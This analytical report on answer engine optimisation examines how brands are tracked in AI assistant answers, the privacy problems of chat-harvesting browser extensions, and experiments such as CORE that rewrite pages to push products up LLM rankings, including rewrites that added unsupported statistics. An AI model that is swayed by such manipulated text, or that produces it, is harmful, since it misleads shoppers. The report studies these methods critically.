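
Schulte and colleagues found less agreement on brands than the average in *Ask Again*. When they repeated prompts within 24 hours, the overlap in brands was 0.48 for consumer electronics, 0.46 for telecoms and 0.33 for sports goods. Their choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. One of the eight laptop questions is how a notebook differs from a laptop, which gives an assistant no particular reason to name a brand.

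Kumar's data look much steadier, with 77.5 percent of combinations all or nothing, but in 63.2 percent the brand never appeared. More than half of the brands he analysed were small or niche, and a brand that is never recommended has a stable visibility score of zero. On questions that didn't name a brand, household names such as Nike appeared in 73 percent of answers in their first tracking run, established mid-sized brands in 44 percent and small ones in 11 percent. Scores should follow fame to some extent, and Kumar sorted the brands partly by their press coverage and Wikipedia articles, so this result is more a check that the measure behaves sensibly than a discovery.

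Sentiment is far noisier than visibility. Among combinations with at least three mentions, Kumar found that 45.5 percent switched between positive and negative descriptions from run to run. Only 6.8 percent of all the combinations he tracked had a mention rate between 30 and 70 percent, the range he counts as flipping between presence and absence. A language model assigned the sentiment labels, so some of the switching may come from inconsistent labeling rather than from the assistants' answers. Either way, one bad week of sentiment scores is weak evidence that assistants are describing a brand more negatively.

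### Turnover among cited sources

Profound's *AI Search Volatility* reports that up to 90 percent of cited sources can change over time. The company compared answers to about 80,000 prompts per platform from 11–13 June 2025 with answers to the same prompts from 11–13 July. It measured citation drift, the percentage of web domains in the later answers that were missing from the earlier ones. Drift over the month was 59.3 percent for Google AI Overviews, 54.1 percent for ChatGPT, 53.4 percent for Microsoft Copilot and 40.5 percent for Perplexity. Between January and July, it was 70 to 90 percent.

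The monthly figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the sources vary when the same prompt is repeated within a day. Schulte and colleagues measured this and found an average overlap in sources of between 0.32 and 0.43. If the two lists are about the same length, roughly 40 to 50 percent of the domains in the second answer were missing from the first. Profound's monthly drift of 40 to 59 percent is hardly any higher. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts in different countries, but much of the change Profound measured over a month may be variation it would have seen within a day. Its six-month figure of 70 to 90 percent is too high to explain this way, so some of that change is probably real.

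SISTRIX, which also sells search data, also reports frequent changes in sources in *AI Citation drift*. It followed 82,619 prompts for 17 weeks and found that Google replaced 56 percent of its sources each week and ChatGPT replaced 74 percent. ChatGPT's weekly figure is well above the 54 percent that Profound found over a month, though a week should show less change than a month if sources are replaced gradually. Differences in the firms' methods and samples presumably explain some of the gap.

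An assistant can cite a running magazine in June and a shoe forum in July and recommend Halden both times, so none of these figures shows that 90 percent of brand mentions change. Schulte and colleagues found an overlap from one day to the next of 0.45 to 0.59 for brands, compared with 0.34 to 0.42 for sources. Mentions and citations can also move in opposite directions. *AI Search Citations*, from another vendor, BrightEdge, reports that links to review and editorial sites fell by 33 to 50 percent while mentions of those sites in the text rose by 20 to 25 percent.

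The sources an AI answer cites don't fully determine which brands it lists. *Ask Again* found that ChatGPT answers that came from the same search query and cited the same domains still differed in which items they listed or in what order. Profound's customers have good reason to check their citations often because the cited sources change, but the rate of that change is a poor estimate of how unstable their visibility is.

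### Whether customers get the same answers

A precise score can still be based on answers to the wrong prompts. According to Profound's *FAQ*, customers write the prompts they track, with optional AI-assisted suggestions. A shoe company's marketers may well ask about "stability footwear" when its customers ask why their feet hurt. Profound's *About Prompt Volumes* warns that teams may monitor prompts based on SEO assumptions instead of real questions, though it is also promoting the product meant to fix that problem.

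Some evidence suggests that answers vary less when professionals write the prompts. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues wrote 50 of their 200 prompts themselves and took the rest from existing collections, including one of real chatbot conversations. Answers to their own prompts were noticeably more stable. A dashboard built on a marketing department's tidy questions may therefore make an assistant look more consistent than it is for shoppers.

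The SparkToro study is more encouraging about wording. People who wrote their own prompts for the same need worded them very differently, with an average similarity of only 0.081, where identical prompts would score 1. *Study* reports that the assistants still returned much the same core brands. If this holds generally, a tracker's prompts need to match what a shopper wants, but not the shopper's exact words.

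Personalisation is a harder problem. Profound found that a user's saved details change which products AI systems recommend. It invented seven users, each with a file of memories, and an eighth with none, then ran 14 shopping prompts for electronics ten times for each user on each system. When the same user repeated a question, the recommendations overlapped by about 42 percent on ChatGPT and 18 percent on Muse Spark. Between a user with relevant memories and the user with none, the overlap was roughly half that.

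A tracker that asks from a blank account measures the answers a user with no history would get, and few regular users have no history. It could track several invented customers instead, but Halden would then need 3,850 runs a month for seven profiles at 550 runs each, and that covers only one assistant. The invented profiles would also have to resemble real customers, which is the same problem the prompts have.

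Results also depend on how answers are collected, because an assistant's app and its API can differ in their model, their instructions and when they search the web. Ranqo uses APIs, and to save money it lets ChatGPT and Claude search only about once a week for each brand. Between searches, they answer from training alone. The ChatGPT that shoppers use determines when to search, so Kumar's scores for these two assistants partly describe a product that shoppers don't use. His stability figures may also be distorted, since an assistant that isn't searching has one less source of variation.

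The browser capture that Profound describes is the better method in principle, and both university studies also collected answers from the assistants' public web pages. But when no user is logged in, the answers still aren't personalized to a particular user. According to Search Engine Land, Fishkin and O'Donnell did not settle how closely API answers match the ones people get. No study has yet compared Profound's scores with the answers that its clients' customers received, and only the assistants' owners have the data to do so.

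### Prompt panels and the people in them

Profound estimates demand using prompt panels, which work like television audience surveys. A company records what a group of people do and scales the result up to the whole population. Profound licenses tens of millions of prompts a month from outside panel providers. It then applies statistical corrections for differences between the panel and the public, such as age and location, and its engineers describe scaling up the panel's keyword counts to all users worldwide.

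Suppose a panel of one million people represents 100 million users, so each member stands for 100. If 300 members ask about shoes for flat feet in a month, the estimate is 30,000 people. If the panel has half as many young people as it should, the company counts each young member twice. An estimate based on 300 members could be off by about 11 percent either way by chance. But if only four members ask about shoes for flat-footed hikers, the estimate is 400, and the true number could easily be anywhere from about 110 to 1,000. Panels are therefore good for large topics but poor for the narrow ones that a small brand often cares about most.

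Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody has measured. People who let a company record their chats may be less concerned about privacy than others of the same age in the same town, and may ask different questions about their health or money. Profound claims "low bias, and unmatched accuracy" for its data, but outsiders can't check this because the assistants' owners don't publish how often people ask about each topic. Coverage is strongest in the US, the UK and some European markets, and the earlier data come mostly from ChatGPT.

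Profound says that, in addition to the members' double consent, the providers anonymise the data, that it anonymises and aggregates them further, and that they comply with the GDPR and the CCPA, the European and Californian privacy laws. A chart of how many people asked about running shoes reveals little about any of them, but it is made from chats that can reveal a great deal and that must exist somewhere before a company can aggregate them.

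Some companies have collected such chats under false pretences. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported on eight browser extensions that offered services such as ad blocking and VPNs and had more than eight million users in all. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* lists Urban VPN Proxy as the largest, with six million users on Chrome alone. The extensions intercepted conversations with eight assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They did so even when their protection features were off, according to Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025). Slashdot's *Browser Extensions With 8 Million Users Collect Extended AI Conversations*, an extract from Ars Technica's report, adds that the chats were for sale for marketing purposes. Seven of the extensions carried "Featured"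 badges, which are supposed to show that Google or Microsoft considers them good quality.

SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages* explains how this kind of collection works. A chatbot's web page uses standard browser functions to send a question and receive the answer. An extension can replace those functions with versions that also keep a copy of both. Lee Dryburgh, an AI consultant whose research the article describes, found that the people collecting chats replaced users' identities with codes but kept the conversations in full. Some contained names, birth dates, medical details and immigration status, and a code does little to protect users who have typed their own names into the chat.

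Dryburgh has separately accused Profound, which is not a subject of Koi's findings, of using chats collected through browser extensions. Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers*, an extract from The Register, quotes a sales email offering access to more than 150 million conversations, described as "primarily clickstream data" (records of what people do online) from users who had agreed to tracking. A Profound spokesperson called Dryburgh's claim "absurd" and said that all its data were "100 percent opt-in". According to Mr Branding's *Who's Listening?* (2025), a blog's account of a PCMag investigation, Profound also said it doesn't collect the chats itself, and it sent Dryburgh a cease-and-desist letter.

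Dryburgh's claim remains an allegation, partly because an honest panel can also use a browser extension. Before agreeing, its members must be clearly told what they are installing and what it records. Profound's FAQ calls its panel providers "well-known" but doesn't name them, so neither its customers nor the public can look up what the panel members were told.

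## Can a company change what AI answers say about it?

A company can change what AI answers say about it. Rewriting existing pages, the method researchers have tested most, usually has little effect if the facts stay the same. Getting a page into the assistant's own search results matters much more. It also helps if the model already learned about the brand in training, but a marketing team can't make that happen within a few months.

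### Five routes into an answer

Halden, the invented shoemaker, could try five ways to get into more answers. The times below are estimates based on how the systems work, because most experiments test a page immediately after changing it.

| Route | What Halden does | How soon it could work | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Lets search crawlers read its site | Days to weeks | A crawler has to visit and the search engine has to index the page |
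| Ranking | Publishes pages that match shoppers' questions and gets other sites to link to them | Weeks for a new page, months for links | A new page can rank once it is in the index, but links depend on other people |
| Rewriting | Changes the wording or layout of its existing pages | Hours to weeks | The change takes effect when the engine reads the new version |
| Earned media | Gets reviewers, newspapers and forum users to write about its shoes | Weeks to months | Somebody else has to try the shoes and decide to publish |
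| Training data | Becomes widely discussed across the web | Months to years | The text has no effect until a developer trains and releases a new model |

One simple requirement is that AI search tools can access a company's pages. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in search with a snippet. ChatGPT has a similar limit. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) examined 22,315 ChatGPT citations and found that ChatGPT's own searches had returned every cited page. But a site that already lets the crawlers in has nothing more to gain from improving access.

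### The experiment behind the 40 percent claim

The most quoted number in the field comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the term generative engine optimization. Its benchmark, GEO-bench, has 10,000 questions, including real searches from Bing and Google, essay questions from an Oxford college and questions generated by GPT-4. About 80 percent of the questions ask for information, and only 10 percent concern a transaction such as a purchase.

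For each question, the researchers took the text of Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer with citations. Then they picked one of the pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again. They tried nine kinds of rewriting. Three added quotations, statistics or references to sources. Five made the text more authoritative, simpler, more fluent, more technical or richer in unusual words. The ninth was keyword stuffing, the old SEO trick of repeating the words people search for.

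Their main measure, the position-adjusted word count, gives a page credit for each sentence that cites it, with less credit for later sentences:

Score = sum of (words in each sentence citing the page × e^(−sentence position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

The researchers then scale the scores so that they add up to 100 percent across all the cited pages. If one sentence cites several pages, the researchers divide its word count equally among them.

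Suppose an answer about running shoes has four sentences and 80 words:

| Sentence | Page cited | Words | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running magazine | 20 | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| 2 | Halden | 10 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 3 | Pell | 20 | 0.47 | 9.4 |
| 4 | Halden | 30 | 0.37 | 11.0 |

Halden's page supports half of the words, but its score is (6.1 + 11.0) ÷ 42.1, or about 41 percent. Suppose Halden adds a quotation to its page, and in the next answer the model moves the 30-word sentence from the end to the beginning. Halden's score rises to 59 percent, a relative gain of 45 percent, even though a shopper who reads the whole answer learns the same things.

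In the experiment, an unchanged page scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41 percent. This result is the source of the "up to 40%" figure that AEO sellers often quote. Statistics raised the score to 25.2, fluent prose to 24.7 and references to 24.6. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7. An authoritative tone raised it to 21.3, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement.

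They also tested some of the methods on Perplexity, where quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1 and keyword stuffing again lowered it. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) points out that this test used 200 examples and that the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

The same limit applies to the main experiment, where the model already had all five pages. The 41 percent is a gain in a page's weighted words. It doesn't measure how many more people will see the brand or how much more often the engine will find the page. Martinez also notes that the method did little to ensure that added facts and sources were true. In one of the paper's examples, a page about Swiss chocolate gained 132 percent after the rewriting model credited a figure to "The International Chocolate Consumption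 Research Group".

### Rewriting on newer models and real products

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested most of these methods, along with two of its own, on about 1,900 queries in six areas: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite, instead of counting words.

Only three of 54 combinations of method and area gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, all in product recommendations. The largest gain, about a third of a place, came from putting a summary for the language model at the top of a retail page, but this left 61 percent of pages where they were and moved 13 percent down. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method gave a significant gain, and in retail every method worsened the average position.

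Puerto and colleagues then moved the page to the top of the list that the model reads, without changing its text. In retail this gained 2.8 places, nearly eight times as much as the best rewrite. They conclude that traditional SEO matters more than rewriting for the model. But they moved the page by hand, so the experiment shows that a high position is valuable without showing that SEO can get a page there.

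The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things, since a page can get more words in an answer without the model citing it any earlier. The position-adjusted scores in the GEO paper rose for eight of the nine methods, although Puerto and colleagues argue that they generally fell, which would support their own result. The different measures and models are therefore a better explanation for the disagreement.

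Rewriting has a slightly better chance of working in shopping. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 requests based on posts in a Reddit forum about durable products, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. In the main test, they rewrote one listing for each of 2,000 requests and had five newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank all ten listings.

A seller who asked GPT-5 to make a listing rank higher would have raised it by an average of 0.56 places, while the same request to GPT-4o mini would have lowered it by 0.36. More elaborate instructions often gave worse results. With GPT-4.1, 11 of 15 common prompts did worse than the one-sentence request, and making the listing sound like an advertisement lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places.

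Bagga and colleagues then had a program revise the 15 recipes by trial and error, which improved results for 63 of the 75 combinations of recipe and ranking model. The revised recipes came to resemble each other in keeping the facts, using words that buyers would be likely to use, and making the text easy to scan. But much of the improvement came from repairing bad recipes. When GPT-5 did the ranking, the best revised recipe gained only 0.11 of a place, while GPT-5's own rewrite from the one-sentence request gained 0.41. A seller may therefore gain more from a better chatbot than from a better recipe, which would weaken the case for buying recipes.

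Two studies from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) gave four models a shopping question and five real product pages from the Italian market. They rewrote one page without changing its facts, either by adding headings and putting the main points first, by making the prose more fluent, or by using an authoritative tone. Over 24 questions, rewriting moved the page up by an average of 0.02 of a place, and the 95 percent interval excludes an average gain above 0.05. When they changed only the names, the page ranked 0.44 of a place higher with the real brand and product names than with invented ones.

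In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect. They published products from 80 invented brands on a real website, with six versions of each product. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price. One had a plain description and reviews, and the text of each of the other five was rewritten with a different method. ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok then each opened the six pages and ranked them.

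If the text made no difference, each version would come first about 17 percent of the time. The version from a method called CORE came first for 76 percent of the brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, while the plain version came first for at most 10 percent. Adding statistics was one of the best-performing methods in the 2023 paper, but here it came first only 5 to 11 percent of the time. In all 80 cases, it also added numbers to the description that the product's specifications didn't support.

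CORE repeatedly shows a text to a ranking model, checks where the product ranks and revises the text. In this study, the last rounds used ChatGPT's rankings, so the texts were tuned on one of the systems later used to test them. The result also didn't hold for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which, given the same texts through its API, ranked the CORE version last on average and chose the plain version most often. A company that tuned its pages for ChatGPT could rank lower on Claude without noticing.

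The order of the links mattered too. On ChatGPT, CORE won 74 percent of the time with the links in one fixed order and 94 percent with the order reversed. On Gemini, it won less than 30 percent of the time in either fixed order and 83 percent when the researchers shuffled the links separately for each brand.

The two studies are consistent if wording matters mostly when products are otherwise alike. Kong and colleagues tested six identical products under brand names the models had no information about, so little besides the text could affect the answers. Monaco and colleagues used real products that differed in substance. Their rewrites were also much gentler than CORE's, and only a test of CORE on real competing products would show how much of the gap in results comes from the method. Most brands are in the situation Monaco and colleagues tested. Halden's rivals, for example, sell different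 shoes under names that people and models recognise.

### Getting into the assistant's search results

All these experiments give the model its pages or the links to them, so they skip the step that eliminates most pages. Chen and Koudas studied that step using 158,099 answers collected over 90 days in 2026. Their questions covered home internet in the United States, a market with a few large brands, and software that helps architecture and construction firms write proposals, a market with small vendors. They then asked the models the same questions through the models' APIs. ChatGPT's API shows the searches it ran and the ranked list of pages it got back.

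For each home internet question, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 44 percent of the pages at the top of its own list, 12 percent of those in sixth to tenth place and 3.5 percent of those in eleventh to twentieth.

Position in that list also explained far more of the variation in citations than the pages' own features did. Among pages from the same website, how often ChatGPT's search found a page and how often it put the page in the top five accounted for 32 percent of the variation, while fourteen features of the pages themselves accounted for 2.8 percent. In the software market the figures were 30 and 10 percent, but with fewer pages, that difference could be due to chance.

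Comparing pages within one website keeps differences between websites from distorting tests of AEO advice. When Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same site, those with a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) had 3 percent fewer citations than those without one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the websites, pages with FAQ blocks had 18 percent more citations, but the websites that AI systems cite most also use FAQ blocks more, on 43 percent of their pages compared with 23 percent for the least cited. Summary boxes, author details, page speed and schema.org markup (labels in a page's code that describe its contents to machines) also lost their apparent benefit in the same-site comparison.

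The only kind of feature that passed all five of the researchers' statistical tests was how closely a page's title and best-matching paragraph fit the questions people ask. Pages that were one standard deviation better on either measure had about 15 percent more citations. If Halden wants to appear in answers about flat feet, it should therefore have a page called something like "Running shoes for flat feet", which is sensible but long-standing SEO advice.

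ChatGPT, however, doesn't use Google's search. Of the pages it retrieved, 97 percent were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and 99 percent from Bing's top 30. About half came from websites that had a different page in Google's top 50. ChatGPT also wrote new queries each time, and those from two runs on the same day overlapped by less than 3 percent. This weakens the sceptics' argument that a company needs only a good search ranking to do well in AI answers. Search does determine what the model reads, but a page's rank on Google is a poor guide to its rank in ChatGPT's search. The study used small models through APIs, and the consumer apps may search differently.

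Rewriting can even hurt a page at this stage. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticises earlier tests for assuming that the model still receives a page after it is rewritten, and also runs rewritten pages through a simulated search. According to Kong and colleagues, its results show that gains in the final answer can be lost earlier in the process. If Halden replaced the plain words "flat feet" with an expert's quotation about overpronation, the new page might suit a model better but never reach it.

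A good position doesn't last, either. Chen and Koudas compared ChatGPT's citations in different two-week periods. Periods two weeks apart shared 40 percent of the variation between pages, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14 percent. This supports Profound's case for continuous tracking, but it also means a customer may have to win the same citation again.

### Coverage by others and the model's memory

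Many AEO advisers tell brands to focus less on their own websites and more on earned media. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the study they usually cite, compared AI search with Google. It found that the AI systems strongly favoured independent reviews and publications over brands' own pages and social media, while Google's results were more balanced. It advises marketers to "dominate earned media".

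Later data from Chen and Koudas make this look too general. For home internet, 83 percent of Gemini's citations went to third-party sites, but 64 percent of ChatGPT's went to internet providers' own sites. ChatGPT often read Reddit threads but seldom cited them. So even within one market, a company might need coverage from reviewers for Gemini and better product pages for ChatGPT.

Earned media seems to matter most for brands that few people know. When an answer in the software market cited a third-party page that named a small vendor, the odds that ChatGPT also named the vendor were about 40 times higher. For the large internet providers, the odds were about four times higher. These are associations, and a vendor that gets reviews may also have a better product. But the difference makes sense, because the models had little information about the small vendors and had to get their names from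 the search results.

A famous brand needs less help to appear in AI answers. In 46 percent of cases where ChatGPT's home internet answers mentioned a brand that the user hadn't named, none of the cited pages named it either. ChatGPT was also more likely to search for a brand by name when it already associated the brand with the question. It did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent otherwise.

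Monaco and colleagues found no sign that web search gives smaller brands a fairer chance. In their audit of 19,200 answers, a brand with ten times as many Google searches for its name appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred when the models couldn't search the web, and in 0.89 more when they could. Some of this preference for popular brands may be deserved, since brands often become popular for good reasons. The preference in their experiment with invented names is harder to justify, because the product and its description stayed the same.

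Fame can also hurt a company. Chen and Koudas had ChatGPT's model rank products from factual descriptions, with and without the brand names. With the names visible, Google Fiber reached the top three 12 percentage points more often and the cable company Spectrum 33 points less often. The model had evidently learned that cable is a poor answer to a question about fibre. A company that wants to influence answers through training data therefore needs many people to write good things about it before the next model's training cutoff. Chen and Koudas suggest that changing a model's information about a brand could work well, but they call this a hypothesis and didn't test it.

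### What happens when competitors do the same

In most of these experiments, one company optimises while its rivals do nothing. Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the ten companies in a product list used the same method, from one to all ten. The first to adopt it gained the most, and the average gain shrank towards zero as the others adopted it.

The gain from optimising had to shrink because a list has a fixed number of places. If ten shoemakers fill places one to ten, their average place is 5.5 whether none of them optimises or all of them do. If all ten pay for the same service and get equally good results, they stay in the same places and have each paid a fee.

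When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the score of the page that Google ranked fifth rose 115 percent, while the top page's score fell 30 percent. They see this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones. It also means that the top page can lose visibility even when it is optimised, though it might have lost more otherwise.

Walmart and Target, both Profound customers, sell many of the same things. Profound can't put both first in an answer about air fryers, but it can still sell to both, since neither would want to stop while the other continued. Demand for AEO could therefore be strong and lasting, and Profound's investors could benefit, even if its customers as a group gained nothing.

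Mentions are less strictly zero-sum than ranks, because an answer can name six brands instead of five. Bagga and colleagues leave open whether widespread optimisation would end in an arms race or settle down, and whether it would make product listings more or less informative.

### Google's advice and the practitioners' reply

In its guide for website owners, Google says AI features don't need separate optimisation. It recommends ordinary SEO and original content, such as a first-hand review rather than a summary of other people's reviews.

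The guide also says that site owners don't need special markup or llms.txt files, which present a site's contents in a form meant for language models. They don't need to break their text into small chunks or rewrite it for AI systems either. The guide says that seeking "inauthentic mentions" on other sites is less useful than it might seem, and that mass-producing pages for every variation of a question can break Google's spam rules. When the guide came out, the SEO consultant Pedro Dias guessed that "the GEO bros will not be happy", according to a collection of posts on Search Engine Roundtable.

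Trevor Pyle, Profound's head of marketing, compared AEO with SEO in *The search shift* (2026), an article published by Ramp, one of Profound's best-known customers. Like Cadwallader, he rejected the idea that AEO is "just SEO with a new coat of paint", saying that SEO revolves around keywords and Google, while AEO revolves around conversations and differs by platform. But he also said that brands should treat AEO as an extension of SEO and that SEO teams are the best people to run it. Eric Wu, who leads both at Ramp, thinks that from first principles the two "aren't all that different".

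The practical disagreement is smaller than the slogans make it seem. Google is probably right that the tricks don't help, since Chen and Koudas found no benefit from FAQ blocks or special markup on other companies' systems either. Pyle still recommends FAQs and bullet points because AI systems can extract them easily, but the evidence for this advice is poor. There is better evidence for his advice to be well known, answer questions in depth and appear on third-party sites. He is also right that the platforms differ, so a company could follow Google's guide perfectly and still be missing from the pages that ChatGPT retrieves.

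Wu advises learning how the systems work and then testing, because the tactics keep changing. Profound's best-known success story, which comes from his company, would have benefited from this approach.

### Ramp's sevenfold rise

Ramp sells software for accounts payable, the bills a company owes its suppliers, but it had very low visibility in AI answers on that subject. Ramp noticed in Profound's data that AI systems often cited pages about automation and software comparisons. It published two pages aimed at answer engines, one on accounts payable software for small businesses and one on software for large businesses. It also published similar pages, such as a list of the top six products.

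Profound reports that Ramp's visibility then rose from 3.2 to 22.2 percent "within a month", and that it moved from 19th to 8th place among fintech brands in accounts payable. The two pages collected more than 300 citations in a month. Sequoia Capital repeated the sevenfold figure when explaining why it had invested.

The case study gives inconsistent figures for the size of the rise and how long it took. A panel on the same page compares 1 December 2024 with 15 February 2025, eleven weeks apart, and shows a visibility score of 22.2 percent and a change of 12.2 percent. The score started at 10 percent and slightly more than doubled if the change is in percentage points, or started at almost 20 percent if the change is relative. Neither matches a starting point of 3.2 percent. Profound may have used different dates or sets of prompts for the two figures, but it doesn't explain the difference.

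Multiples also make a gain look larger when the starting score is near zero. A rise of 19 points from 3.2 percent multiplies the score by about seven, while the same rise from 40 percent would multiply it by about one and a half. Ramp chose accounts payable because its score there was so low, and unusually low scores tend to recover somewhat without any help. Profound doesn't give the number of answers behind the scores, so readers can't calculate the sampling error.

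The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Between December and February, the assistants may have changed their models or started to search the web more often, and Ramp may have advertised more or received more press coverage. Any of these could have raised Ramp's score without the new pages. Profound also selected this case. Its customer page advertises a 20-fold rise in visibility for one company and an 800 percent boost for another, but includes no customer whose score stayed flat. Among hundreds of customers, a few would see very large gains in some months even if the product did nothing.

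Still, Ramp's pages probably did help. The company wrote new pages, whereas most of the disappointing experiments tested rewording old ones. The new pages' titles closely matched questions that buyers ask, which is the only page feature that Chen and Koudas found to be reliably associated with more citations. The 300 citations are also more direct evidence than the visibility score, since an assistant can't cite a page that doesn't exist. They show that the assistants used the pages, but they don't show that the pages caused the assistants to name Ramp more often.

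A randomised trial could measure how much the pages helped. Ramp could list 40 subjects on which it has no dedicated page, such as expense reports or travel cards, and fix the prompts for each before writing any pages. It would then pick 20 subjects at random, publish pages on those, and publish none on the other 20 for three months. If its visibility rose from 5 to 20 percent on the first group and from 5 to 12 percent on the second, the pages would account for about 8 points of the 15-point rise.

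Such a trial could detect a large effect. If the change in visibility typically varied by 15 points from one subject to another, 40 subjects would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 13 points. Ramp's claimed 19-point effect would be easy to detect, but a 5-point effect would require about 280 subjects. Few companies have that many, but Profound could pool results from the more than a thousand brands it serves. Ramp could publish the remaining 20 pages after the trial, so the main drawback would be a three-month delay for half the pages.

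## Do AI answers bring customers?

AI answers get people to look at the products they name, but it is much less certain that those people then buy. In 2025, links in ChatGPT brought a large sample of online shops less than 0.1% of their revenue. But most people who act on an AI answer don't click its links, so shops credit their visits to something else.

### The audience and its questions

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app reached a billion users in October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

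*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 usage research, which found that only 2.1 percent of ChatGPT conversations involve products people can buy. If each of OpenAI's users had five conversations a week, that would still be about 126 million product conversations weekly.

Profound gives a much higher figure for a related question. TechIntelPro's *Profound launches Shopping Analysis for AI answer engines* reports that Profound's research found product suggestions the user didn't ask for in over a third of AI conversations. Both figures could be right, since someone who asks how to sleep better may get a mattress recommendation without wanting to shop. But a third of all conversations, including those about code and homework, is hard to believe. Profound's sample may have included many questions like the one about sleep.

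TechIntelPro's claim that over 60 percent of consumers start their product research with an AI assistant instead of a search engine is also doubtful. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume was a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search.

Part of the "massive migration" from search engines that Profound's backers describe is happening within Google. Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, has more than a billion monthly users. But more queries don't necessarily mean more visits to websites, as The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models* points out.

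ChatGPT seems to replace some ordinary searches. Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Households that started using ChatGPT searched slightly more at first, but after about five months they searched 39 percent less than before. These households chose when to start, so something else in their lives may explain part of the drop.

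A better test came in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. Among households that already used ChatGPT without accounts, conventional searches did not clearly change overall, but they fell by 36 percent in those that had searched little before. A brand that relies on search traffic therefore has a defensive reason to care about AI answers, even if they send it few visitors.

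### From an answer to a visit

Shi and colleagues found that users followed a link to another website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Over ten months, 74 percent of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. People also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't call for a link, such as drafting emails, which lowers its rate. But one session can contain several questions, so the gap per question may be wider.

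People don't seem to ignore AI answers, so low click rates aren't necessarily bad news for brands. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied a panel of people who had agreed to share their AI conversations and browsing. When an answer named one of twenty large retailers, they checked what the same person did in the next 24 hours. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, a competitor of Profound that also gains if AI answers matter, and they don't disclose the panel's size.

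The main results cover people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week and hadn't mentioned the shop to the assistant. When the assistant named a specific product to these people, 2.07 percent of answers led to a visit to that product's page within a day. In earlier weeks, the same people had visited those pages at a rate of 0.02 percent. Searches for the product's name rose from 0.4 to 9.3 per 100 answers.

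Iannelli and Ai checked whether assistants were naming popular products that these shoppers would have looked at anyway. On 44 percent of the days when the shoppers opened any product page at the shop, they viewed a product from the answer they had received. When the researchers swapped in an answer that someone else had received to a similar request, the shoppers had viewed a product from it on 1.5 percent of those days.

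Some shoppers may also have had the product in mind already. They had mentioned only 8 percent of the matched products in their messages before the answer, and excluding those barely changed the result. But an observational study can't rule out that some were thinking of a product they didn't mention.

The effect also depends on how the assistant names a shop. Visits rose by 5.1 per 100 answers when it named a specific product at the shop, by 3.6 when it only suggested the shop, and by 0.9 when it mentioned the shop in passing. A visibility score counts each of these as one mention. If the same is true for brands, a company could raise its score through passing mentions and gain very few visits.

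Familiar brands may also get more clicks from a recommendation. Bazaarvoice, which sells software for customer reviews, found that 65 percent of AI shoppers click on brands they know, according to a headline in Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's MarTech, AI & CX News* (2026). A new brand that pays to get into an answer could lose the click to a famous brand in the same list.

Suppose assistants name the Halden Arc, and a shop that sells it, in 10,000 answers. At the panel's rates, about 207 of those answers would lead to a visit to the shoe's page at that shop, and about 930 to a search for the shoe's name. Some of the searchers would probably buy from other shops, so Halden would still make sales that the first shop lost.

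### From a visit to a sale

Kaiser and Schulze have the best data on purchases. They studied 973 online shops with $20 billion in combined annual revenue, from August 2024, when ChatGPT began linking to shops, through July 2025. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, the market research company that supplied the data, though the company had no role in designing the study or interpreting its results.

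The table covers the last six months. Revenue per visit is calculated from the study's totals. The last column gives the odds of a purchase after the researchers adjusted for differences between websites, devices and months.

| How the visitor arrived | Visits (millions) | Revenue ($ millions) | Revenue per visit | Odds of a purchase, compared with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT link | 4.1 | 6.1 | $1.47 | n/a |
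| Ad on social media | 337.5 | 145.5 | $0.43 | 53% lower |
| Unpaid search result | 1,427.3 | 2,595.4 | $1.82 | 13% higher |
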